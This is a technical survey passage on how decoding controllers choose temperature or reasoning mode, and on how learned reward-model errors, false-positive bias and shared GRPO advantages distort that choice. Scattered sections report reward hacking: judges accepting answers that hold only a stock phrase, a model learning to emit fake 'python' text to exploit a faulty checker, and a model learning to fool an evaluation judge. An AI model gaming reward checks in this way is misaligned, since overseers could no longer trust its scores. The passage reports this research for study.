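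Differences between positive temperatures are harder to establish. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) reports results for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 answers per question at each of 12 positive temperatures. Average accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures, but the best temperature differed between individual AIME questions. These differences don't show up in the average because easy questions dominate it, and the models solve those at every temperature.

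Some of the evidence for these preferences is thin. In their case study, the model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, two successes would still fall under the same temperature half the time. An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 provides stronger evidence. Once the researchers had excluded lucky guesses, the model solved no more problems with 13,312 attempts at a single temperature than with 1,024. Using several temperatures let it solve two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.67 percentage points.

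*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming problems, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and up to about 10,000 on harder programming problems. The work took about 14,000 GPU-hours.

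Orly and colleagues found that success rates follow one of two patterns as temperature rises. Either greedy decoding solves the question and the success rate falls from there, or greedy decoding fails and the success rate climbs to a single peak before falling. Their curve-fitting method allows only one peak, so evidence for the single-peak pattern has to come from the raw measurements. They report that very few questions deviated in those measurements, mostly by amounts that chance could explain.

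To see how much temperature matters, researchers defined a question's efficient range as all temperatures with at least half its best success rate. Easy questions have wide ranges that overlap, so one temperature suits nearly all of them. The ranges narrow slowly as questions get harder. Among the hardest mathematics questions, the temperature that suited the most questions was in the efficient range for between a third and two thirds of them, depending on the model.

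Large relative differences occur mostly on hard questions, where both success rates are low and the absolute gap is small. If one temperature solves a question 2% of the time and another 1%, the gap equals two standard errors only after about 1,200 answers per temperature. At 0.2% and 0.1%, this takes about 12,000. Even 1,500 answers per temperature would not reliably distinguish 72% from 70%, since two standard errors would still be about 3.3 points.

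Orly and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among temperatures, using the same split for every question. For some numbers of attempts, the best mixture did about 10% better than any fixed temperature, but most of that advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to the number of attempts. This does not measure what a controller could gain by reading the prompt. With only one attempt, a mixture chosen in advance can't beat the best single temperature, but a controller that reads the prompt still could.

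A controller needs a feature of the prompt that predicts the best temperature, and the evidence that difficulty does so is mixed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that harder problems tend to have higher optimal temperatures. Orly and colleagues found the same on mathematics for three of their models, excluding questions whose best temperature was close to zero. For Qwen3-8B, however, the average best temperature fell from 1.14 on the easiest of the remaining questions to 0.99 on the hardest. Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning. Apart from *Blind Men and the Elephant*, most of these experiments used models of at most 20 billion parameters, and Orly and colleagues say the pattern needs testing on larger, more recent ones.

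### When the problem is mild and when it is severe

The controller learns most from one answer when the settings' success rates are far apart. Even if a prompt's success rates matched the published averages for Qwen3-4B, 19.1% without long reasoning and 65.6% with it, the controller would need about seven answers per setting to tell which setting was better.

Repeating a prompt helps mainly when the settings differ greatly. If a program writes 64 answers to one prompt, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and divides them equally between two settings, the estimated difference in success rate has a standard error of about 11 points when success rates are near 70%. Only a difference of about 23 points or more would exceed two standard errors. If the controller sees each prompt once, it has to combine evidence from different prompts. This works when prompts that do better with the same setting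 have similar internal representations in the language model. In the example with reversed 40-point gaps, a controller that could recognise the two kinds of prompt would need only a few dozen answers to learn which setting suits each. Otherwise, it could detect only the average difference of two points.

Small gaps can be worth detecting, even though picking B on the 72/70 prompt loses only two points. The per-answer controller that Su and colleagues trained gained only 1.2 points over the best single setting on MATH, so differences of this size can be the controller's entire benefit. Noise from prompts with small gaps also changes the parameters that the controller uses on prompts with large gaps. A developer who just wants a decent setting can reasonably ignore small gaps.

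The problem is worst when the controller has many similar settings to choose from. Suppose one of ten settings succeeds 72% of the time and the other nine 70%. Even with 4,100 answers from each setting, or 41,000 in total, the best one has the highest observed success rate only about 87% of the time.

A short list of settings reduces this burden, but luck can also distort which settings researchers put on it. Su and colleagues start with a large pool of settings and add them to the list one at a time, aiming to maximize the score of the list's best setting on each validation prompt. This method needs several answers for each prompt and setting. With only one answer each, two copies of a setting with a 70% success rate would appear to complement each other, because at least one would pass 91% of the time.

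## What a learned reward model adds to the problem

The sample sizes so far assume a checker that is always right, but a learned reward model makes scoring errors. Some errors only make the scores noisier or shrink the gap between two settings, and a controller can compensate for both by sampling more answers. But if errors raise the scores more under one setting than under another, the worse setting can get the higher average, and sampling more answers then makes the controller more likely to choose it.

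### How errors change the average score

Reward model errors that average out to zero are the mildest kind. Suppose a reward model outputs the true reward of 0 or 1 plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The gap on the 72/70 prompt is still 2 points, but the variance of each score rises from about 0.21 to 0.46, so it takes about 9,100 answers per setting, instead of 4,100, for the gap to equal two standard errors. A deterministic reward model's errors also act as noise for the controller if they vary from answer to answer but have the same average under every setting.

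A reward model that simply accepts (1) or rejects (0) an answer can't have errors of this kind. An error on a right answer can only lower the score, and an error on a wrong answer can only raise it, so errors bring the average scores of right and wrong answers closer together. Let p be a setting's true accuracy on a prompt, FP the rate of accepting wrong answers and FN the rate of rejecting right ones. A share p of the answers is right, and the reward model accepts 1 − FN of those. The other 1 − p are wrong, and it accepts FP of those. The average score is therefore

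(1 − FN) · p + FP · (1 − p) = FP + (1 − FN − FP) · p

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory of noisy rewards on this formula. The factor J = 1 − FN − FP, known in statistics as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

If the error rates are the same under both settings, FP adds the same amount to both averages, and J multiplies the gap between them. With FN = 0.1 and FP = 0.2, J is 0.7, so A scores 0.704 and B scores 0.690. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. This roughly doubles the number of answers needed, which is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. Raising the learning rate doesn't help, because it increases the noise in the updates as much as the signal.

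Now suppose FP is 0.3 under B and still 0.2 under A. B's average score becomes 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.720, against 0.704 for A, so the worse setting scores higher. B has the higher average about two times in three with 400 answers per setting, and about 94% of the time with 4,100.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects error rates for real scorers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to the 72/70 prompt.

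| Scorer | FP | FN | Average for A | Average for B | Answers per setting for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.700 | 4,100 |
| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.645 | 0.627 | 5,800 |
| Worked example, equal rates | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.704 | 0.690 | 8,600 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.443 | 0.432 | 14,200 |
| Language model as judge | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.697 | 0.687 | 16,900 |
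| Worked example, unequal rates | 0.2 (A), 0.3 (B) | 0.1 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 6,400, in favour of B |

Even the rule-based checker makes errors, so checkers and learned reward models differ only in degree. The rows for real scorers use the same error rates for both settings, but nobody measured whether the rates are equal.

### How little bias it takes

If the false-positive rate is higher under B by an amount d, the measured gap between A and B is

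J · (p_A − p_B) − d · (1 − p_B)

where J is calculated from A's error rates. With J = 0.7, the ranking on the 72/70 prompt reverses once d exceeds 4.7 points. On a prompt with accuracies of 90% and 50%, d would have to exceed 56 points. On a very hard prompt with accuracies of 2% and 1%, 0.7 points is enough. Almost all answers to such a prompt are wrong, so the average score mostly reflects how often each setting produces wrong answers that look right.

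On easier prompts, false negatives matter more. Rejecting right answers 1.9 points more often under A than under B is enough for the reward model to reverse the 72/70 ranking.

A low overall error rate therefore doesn't ensure that a reward model ranks the settings correctly. Suppose a reward model rejects 10% of correct answers under both settings, but accepts 5% of wrong answers under A and 15% under B. It makes fewer errors than one that accepts 20% of wrong answers under both settings, yet it gives B, the less accurate setting, a higher average reward (0.675, compared with 0.662 for A).

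A developer who knows the error rates can solve the formula for p. In the reversed example, this recovers (0.704 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.72 for A and (0.720 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.70 for B. Each setting needs its own error rates, because using the same rates for both rescales their scores equally and leaves them in the wrong order. Gupta and Joshi describe similar corrections in language-model training. One raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with reward models whose error rates the researchers had estimated from labelled answers. Another failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates.

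### Why errors may depend on the setting

The decoding setting affects a reward model's score only through the text. The model's error rates can therefore differ between settings only if its errors depend on some feature of the text other than correctness and the setting changes how common that feature is.

There is good evidence that errors depend on surface features. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a language model on scores from a process reward model, which grades individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in score disappeared. In another, researchers gave language model judges responses that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. These responses are attacks that ordinary sampling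 would rarely produce, so the acceptance rates don't show how often the judges err in normal use.

Temperature can change the form of a text without changing its substance. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The ratings barely changed, but at higher temperatures the responses strayed from the requested format more often and included explanations or irrelevant text. A reward model would score those responses higher if it favoured long answers and lower if it favoured tidy ones. A rule-based checker could also fail to find the result in them. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct but reworded answers.

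Unusual settings can also produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, a problem known as distribution shift. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on different mixtures of text. One learned only from answers written by the language model to be trained, and another only from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked answers. On new pairs of answers from the language model, the first ranked 66.0% correctly and the second 58.7%. On UltraFeedback pairs, the figures were 63.0% and 76.2%. A reward model trained on answers from moderate temperatures may likewise be less accurate at high ones, but the experiment compared text sources, not temperatures. Lower accuracy could raise or lower a setting's average score, depending on whether the additional errors are false positives or false negatives.

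The most direct evidence comes from *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which varied the temperature of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. It used best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The accuracy of the selected answers fell steadily as temperature rose. Up to a temperature of about 0.9, the reward model was getting worse at finding right answers that the language model still produced, since the share of questions with at least one right answer in the sample stayed stable, and so did the accuracy of a majority vote.

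Li and colleagues trace this to rare wrong answers. For most questions, the model had given the highest-scoring wrong answer fewer than five times. Higher temperatures made the wrong answers more varied and so produced more of these rare ones. The researchers suspect that reward models score rare answers inaccurately because few similar answers appear in their training pairs. If so, the false-positive rate rises with temperature, which would bias a controller's training towards high temperatures.

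But best-of-N exaggerates this effect. One wrong answer with an inflated score can spoil a selection from 32 answers, but it has a weight of only 1/32 in the average that a controller learns from. More varied wrong answers also give the reward model more chances to make one large mistake, even if its error rate per answer stays the same. The experiment shows that temperature affects how well a reward model selects answers, but not that a reward model would rank two temperatures in the wrong order.

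*MATO* (2026) presents a method for adapting answers to a user's preferences and uses a surrogate reward to estimate how well an answer fits them. With three answers per question at each setting, the average reward fell from 0.3312 at temperature 0 to 0.2984 at temperature 1. The answers may have become worse, or the scoring may have penalised a change in style. In either case, a controller trained on these scores would favour temperature 0.

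Switching on long reasoning changes the text far more than a small change in temperature does, so a reward model that favours length could distort the choice of reasoning mode more than the choice of temperature. But most biases would be too small to reverse the ranking when the true gap is as large as the 46 points between Qwen3-4B's two modes.

### Do findings on noisy rewards carry over?

Several experiments suggest that language models can learn well from faulty rewards. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code while corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect rewards, and noise only slows training. At J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps.

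This guarantee doesn't extend to controllers. The theory assumes one pair of error rates for all answers. A language model learns which answers to write, and as long as J is positive, right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, so training favours them. A controller instead compares settings, each of which produces a mixture of right and wrong answers. In the reversed example, J is 0.7 under A and 0.6 under B, so right answers score higher on average under both settings, but the controller still learns to prefer B.

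Where the error rates are equal, the theory still predicts the direction of learning correctly, but it underestimates how many answers the controller needs. It describes average updates and leaves out most of the sampling noise, which makes that number grow with 1/J². At J = 0.5, the controller needs about four times as many answers as at J = 1, while the theory predicts twice as many.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested reward noise on Qwen3 8B with 374 Python training problems. For each problem, the model wrote a group of programs, and with a fixed probability the researchers reversed every test result in the group. The average score on 90 validation problems was 0.890 with clean rewards. It stayed within 1 point of that up to 20% noise and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. Reversing a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so at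 20% noise the average update keeps its direction but has 60% of its normal size.

Reward models make errors on individual answers, so the result for noise applied to individual programs is more relevant. At a noise rate of 10%, reversing all the test results of randomly chosen programs lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, while reversing the results of whole groups left it at 0.883. Most of these comparisons are based on a few training runs.

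A loss of one or two points is small for a language model that started at 0.487, but it could cancel a controller's entire gain. The experiment also could not have measured such a difference reliably, because the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. They did only one training run with each judge.

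Errors tied to a feature of the text can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic and built specific faults into an otherwise exact checker. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, measured with the correct checker.

| Fault in the checker during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
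| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With the last fault, the model learned to write what looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number. The researchers saw the same patterns in a 32-billion-parameter model. They also tried a checker that accepted wrong answers of a certain length. This mostly just slowed training, but it did more harm when the rewarded length was close to the length the model's answers already tended towards.

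A controller with a frozen language model can't cause a collapse like the one with "python", because the model's behavior at each setting is fixed. The controller can only choose the setting that already produces the rewarded feature most often. At worst, it settles on the least accurate setting in its list, which lowers accuracy by 2 points on the 72/70 prompt. But a language model in training can exploit a fault in the reward model only after it happens to produce the right kind of text. A controller with a short list tries every setting many times, so it will eventually find one with inflated scores. If the language model is learning at the same time, both problems can occur.

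Egashira and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 during training, so they did not test whether a temperature could trigger these faults. They found that before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems at temperature 1 and 53.3% at 0.6. With J = 0.7, the false-positive rate would have to be about 29 percentage points higher at temperature 1 than at 0.6 for temperature 1 to receive the higher average reward. For an untrained base model like this one, even a poor reward model would probably identify the better temperature.

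Language models sometimes improve without any useful reward, which is another reason for caution. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because training brings out skills the model already has or because the model had seen the test problems before. A new controller has no such skills or memories, so random rewards could not help it learn which setting to choose.

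### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which Razin and colleagues show also matters for training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the answers a language model is likely to write to a prompt. If it is low, likely answers all get nearly the same score, so changing their probabilities barely changes the expected reward and the gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

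To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. They made one perfectly accurate reward model by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, which left a reward variance of 0.111. Other reward models had variances of up to 0.630 but correctly ordered only about 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. The true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and a negative correlation with accuracy.

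A controller needs the settings' average scores to be far apart, so a large overall spread of scores isn't enough. A reward model that reacts more strongly to wording could double the total variance on the 72/70 prompt without giving the controller anything more to learn from. Razin and colleagues' theory also assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the sampling noise that dominates here.

The right fix depends on why the scores are close together. If a reward model scores right answers 0.51 and wrong ones 0.49, the gap and the noise are both 50 times smaller than with a checker. Raising the learning rate corrects this, and so does dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO. But if right answers score only 0.1 higher than wrong ones on average, and differences in style add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, rescaling enlarges the effect of style as much as the effect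 of correctness. Telling A from B on the 72/70 prompt would then take about 500,000 answers per setting.

When quality is a matter of degree, a reward model can order every pair of answers correctly and still rank two settings wrongly. Suppose setting A always produces stories of quality 5, while B produces stories of quality 2 and 7 equally often. A is better on average, by 5 to 4.5. Now suppose the reward model scores the quality-5 stories 4 and the others correctly. It still orders every pair correctly, so a test of accuracy on pairs would not reveal a problem, but A's average score is 4 and B's is 4.5. This could easily matter for temperature, because higher temperatures tend to make answers more varied.

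### When a learned score is the better choice

A graded score can carry more information than a verdict of right or wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training with partial rewards, points out that a single verdict can't show that an answer meets some of a prompt's requirements and misses others. Suppose a prompt has ten requirements, and each answer meets each one independently with probability 0.80 under setting A and 0.75 under setting B. A checker that passes only answers meeting all ten would pass 10.7% under A and 5.6% under B, and the gap would equal two standard errors at about 230 answers per setting. With a score equal to the share of requirements met, the gap would reach two standard errors at about 56 answers per setting.

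The graded score keeps its advantage even when the reward model makes errors. If the model judges each requirement with a false-negative rate of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, and its errors are independent, the comparison takes about 125 answers per setting, little more than half the number needed with a perfect all-or-nothing checker. Real errors are often correlated, which would reduce the benefit. Meeting a larger share of the requirements is also a different goal from meeting all of them, so another pair of settings could rank differently on the two.

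Experiments by Razin and colleagues offer some support for using imperfect scores. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model with high variance raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The advantage didn't last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models and could then decline. The "true" reward was also a reward model, used in place of human judgement, so the experiments didn't compare learned reward models with an exact checker.

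Creative tasks have no checker, so the alternatives to a learned reward model are human ratings of every answer or one fixed setting for all prompts. Dhuliawala and colleagues use a reward model for some of the tasks in their Latent Preference Optimization. Judges that follow a written list of criteria can be fairly reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that even a weak judge of medical answers had a false positive rate of only 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%, measured against a panel of stronger models. That gives J = 0.83, better than the judge of mathematics answers in the earlier table. Creative writing may be harder to judge. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used for evaluation, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on creative-writing prompts.

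No study appears to have trained the same controller once with a checker and once with a learned reward model. Zhou and colleagues, for example, train their temperature policy only on the task's verifiable reward. The disadvantage of learned reward models for choosing settings has therefore been argued but not measured.

Researchers could answer part of the question without training a controller. They could generate answers to mathematics problems at several temperatures, score them with both a checker and a reward model, and compare the reward model's error rates between temperatures. To detect a difference of 4.7 points in the false-positive rate, enough to reverse the 72/70 ranking, they would need about 640 wrong answers per temperature. At accuracies near 70%, they would have to generate roughly 2,200 answers at each temperature to get that many wrong ones.

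## When the setting and the answer are trained on the same reward

With a frozen language model, each setting has a fixed value on each prompt. Some researchers instead train the language model and the controller together, often as a single network. The same reward then trains both the answers and the choice of setting, and every change in how the model answers also changes the values that the controller is learning.

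### One advantage for two kinds of decision

When one network picks a setting s and then writes an answer y, the probability of the pair is

π(s, y | x) = π(s | x) · π(y | x, s)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the REINFORCE update has two parts:

(r − b) · ∇ log π(s | x) + (r − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, s, earlier tokens)

The first part of the update changes the choice of setting, and the second changes the answer's tokens. Both use the same advantage, r − b. The language model needs to learn from the difference in reward between a good and a bad answer under the same setting, but that difference is sampling noise for the choice of setting.

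Sharing the advantage also causes trouble when the reward penalizes some settings. Suppose that, to save computation, a right answer earns 1 with short reasoning and 0.8 with long reasoning. In a group with four right answers of each kind, the mean is 0.9, so each long answer has an advantage of −0.1. The update makes long reasoning less likely, as intended, but it also lowers the probability of every token in the four correct long answers.

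*ADaPT* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the efficiency reward only to the first token, which selects the reasoning mode. With Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 62.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks with 1,031 tokens per answer, compared with 63.3% and 1,540 tokens for ordinary GRPO. When forced to use long reasoning throughout, the trained model scored 63.7% with 1,569 tokens. When forced to use short reasoning, it scored 57.9% with 423. Choosing between the two modes at random, with the same average length of 1,031 tokens, would score about 61.0%, so the model's own choices added about 1.7 points. Some of that gain comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

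### Thinkless and the weight of the first token

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each answer with one of two control tokens, one for long reasoning and one for a short answer. They first fine-tuned the model on pairs of long and short answers to the same questions so that it could write both. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a correct short answer received a reward of 1, a correct long answer slightly less, and a wrong answer −1. The advantage was the reward minus the group's mean reward.

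GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the answers in a group. If L₀ is the control token's term in the objective and T more tokens follow it, the answer contributes

1/(T + 1) · L₀ + 1/(T + 1) · Σₜ Lₜ

The control token therefore has a weight of 1/(T + 1). This is 1/501 for a 500-token answer and 1/10,001, about a twentieth as much, for a 10,000-token answer.

With plain GRPO, the model almost stopped using long reasoning. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 answers generated per update were long. *AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a model that answers questions about documents.

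Fang and colleagues blame the unequal weights. If all answers in a mode had the same length, those weights would change the speed of learning but not its average direction, because failed short answers would still push the model towards long reasoning. But with these two lengths and equal gaps, a model that picks the worse mode 95% of the time would move away from it about ten times more slowly if that mode were the short one.

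Lengths also vary within a mode, and this can reverse the average update. Suppose the model solves a prompt 60% of the time with long reasoning and 50% with short reasoning, and picks each mode half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.55. Right answers have 400 tokens in short mode and 8,000 in long mode, and wrong answers are twice as long. If each answer's advantage is divided by its length, the average is +0.00022 for short mode and +0.00002 for long mode, so the update favours short mode even though it is less accurate. With equal weights, the averages would be −0.05 for short mode and +0.05 for long mode.

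Once a model heavily favours one mode, it has trouble learning to use the other again. *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls this routing collapse. A mode with a small advantage gets more samples and more reinforcement until it replaces the alternative. If the model picks long reasoning 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight samples contain no long answer to compare with the short ones.

Fang and colleagues fix the weighting with Decoupled GRPO, or DeGRPO. It gives the control token a constant weight α and averages over the remaining tokens separately:

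α · L₀ + 1/T · Σₜ Lₜ

The experiments used α = 1/1000. Compared with plain GRPO, this halves the control token's weight in a 500-token answer and multiplies it by ten in a 10,000-token answer. With this setting, the model kept using both modes. The table compares the trained model with the original, which always reasons at length.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Thinkless | Tokens, original | Tokens, Thinkless | Share using long reasoning |
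|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |

The model used long reasoning more often on harder benchmarks, but choosing between short and long reasoning does not explain all of the token savings. On AIME, it used long reasoning for every question, so the 61% reduction in tokens came entirely from making those long answers shorter. The initial fine-tuning probably caused some of the accuracy loss on MATH-500, since fine-tuned versions of the model scored only about 83% there in long mode.

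In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the Thinkless method to two Qwen2.5 models and found a similar trade-off on three mathematics benchmarks. Compared with always using long reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 33% fewer tokens and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model used 42% fewer and lost 0.5 points.

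### A stronger update is not better credit

DeGRPO changes how strongly each result affects the choice of mode. It removes the distortion caused by answer length but does not change the advantage, so a correct answer reached by luck still raises the probability of whichever mode produced it. Giving that choice a larger weight, like raising the learning rate, increases the noise as much as the signal.

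With a smaller weight, the model averages over more answers before its preference changes much, so good and bad luck have more time to cancel out. Fang and colleagues compared α = 0.001 with α = 0.5 and found that the larger value changed the choice of mode too quickly. The model committed early to long reasoning on prompts where short answers did badly at first, before training could improve the short answers.

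Xu and colleagues multiplied the control token's term by a boost factor, in a version of GRPO that also reduced the penalty on long answers. With a factor of 1, the proportions of the two modes hardly changed during training. A factor of 10 worked well, but with larger factors, the model used long reasoning on problems it could have solved without it.

A weight can also fall to zero unintentionally. When training ADaPT, Li and colleagues forced half the answers into each mode, so the recorded probability of the first token was always 50%. GRPO limits how far a token's probability may move from its recorded value. With a limit of 20%, for example, the update stops reinforcing a mode once its probability exceeds 60%. The limit took effect far more often at the first token than elsewhere and removed much of that token's gradient, so Li and colleagues replaced the limit there with a rule that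 keeps the gradient.

Thinkless can learn from noisy advantages because the gap between its modes is often large. In one of the fine-tuned models, before reinforcement learning, long reasoning scored 23 points higher than short answers on AIME 2024 and 11 points higher on MATH-500. On GSM8K the gap was only half a point, so the built-in preference for short answers can determine which mode the model chooses. Even an 11-point gap is hard to measure on one prompt. Training used about 40,000 problems and ran for 600 updates of 128 prompts each, with eight answers per prompt. The model therefore wrote an average of about 15 answers to each problem, so it had to combine evidence from many problems.

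Wang and colleagues give an example of how badly a small group can mislead. In a group of 16 answers, the model gets 13 of 15 right with long reasoning, and its only short answer is right. The observed accuracies are 87% and 100%, so a simple comparison favours the short mode. But even if short answers were right only 60% of the time, groups with a single short answer would show 100% accuracy for the short mode 60% of the time. The researchers add a term that favours the mode the model already prefers when both accuracies are high. This prevents a sudden switch based on too few answers, but it provides no further evidence about the short mode.

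Research on agents suggests how much the weight alone can matter. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to play games and shop on a simulated website. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, only 4% of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens were moves, and the rest were reasoning. They reduced the weight of reasoning tokens and gave extra weight to moves that a frozen copy of the model was uncertain about. With PPO, this raised the final success rate on Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5%. On Sudoku, a 0.5-billion-parameter model improved from 16.2% to 81.4%.

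He and colleagues note that their method does not change how the advantage is calculated. As in Thinkless, the weighting has to be moderate, because giving reasoning tokens no weight eventually made training collapse on the shopping task. A move in Sokoban is only loosely comparable to a choice made at the start, because the move changes the game directly, whereas a control token affects the result only through the text that follows it.

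### Introspective LLM

Zhou and colleagues apply joint training to temperature. Their system, Introspective LLM, adds a small network that reads the language model's internal state before each token. The network first decides whether to keep the current temperature and, if not, draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. At the start of training, it draws a new one half the time, with all values in the range equally likely.

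The training program generates eight answers to each problem and calculates one GRPO advantage per answer from an exact checker's scores. It updates the language model while holding the recorded temperatures fixed, then updates the temperature network while holding the recorded tokens fixed. Zhou and colleagues alternate the updates so that neither policy learns while the other is changing. However, both updates use the same answers and advantages, and a single pass through the model supplies the probabilities for both. Alternating is therefore close to updating both at once, and the program doesn't test the temperatures with the updated model until it generates the next batch of answers.

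On six mathematics benchmarks, the system averaged 30.5% accuracy with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 40.9% with the 4-billion-parameter model. The next-best method, which lowers the temperature on a fixed schedule during each answer, scored 29.4% and 39.7%. The next table gives averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, the three benchmarks on which the researchers also tested simpler versions of their system. TAMPO is the method Dang and colleagues introduced in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*.

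| How the temperature is set | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 35.4% | 46.7% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 36.6% | 47.8% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| Fixed schedule from 1.2 down to 0.1 | 37.2% | 48.7% |
| TAMPO | 36.1% | 48.0% |
| Learned, one per prompt | 35.9% | 49.4% |
| Learned, new value at every token | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Learned, keep or change at every token (full system) | 38.7% | 50.8% |

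The version with one learned temperature per prompt uses that temperature for the whole answer. It did worse than two of the three fixed temperatures with the smaller model, but beat the best of them by 0.6 points with the larger one. These results give little reason to expect a large gain from learning a per-answer temperature jointly with the model.

The full system did best with both models, but its margins depend on few problems. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so solving one more every time would raise a three-benchmark average by 0.8 points. Zhou and colleagues also report how often at least one of eight answers is right. By that measure, the full system with the larger model led its closest rival by 73.5% to 69.2%, a difference of ten problems out of 570. Omni-Math, with more than 4,000 problems, is more reliable, and there the full system with the larger model led by one point.

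These comparisons also combine two effects of the learned temperatures, which determine which answers the language model trains on and control sampling during the test. A system could score higher because training produced a better language model, even if its temperatures didn't help at test time. Testing the trained model at several fixed temperatures would separate the two effects.

### When good tokens rescue a bad temperature

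Zhou and colleagues write that the shared advantage "ensures both policies receive consistent credit assignment". Both policies do get the same credit, but that credit may not reflect the effect one of them had on the reward.

Suppose the model is about to write a digit in a calculation. At temperature 1, the right digit has probability 0.98 and there is one wrong alternative. At temperature 0.6, the probability of the right digit rises to 0.998, and at 1.5 it falls to 0.930. The high temperature is a bad choice because it makes an error far more likely and there is nothing useful to explore. Assume that the rest of the solution leads to a correct final answer 60% of the time if the digit is right and never if it is wrong. The final answer is then correct 59.9% of the time with the low temperature and 55.8% with the high one.

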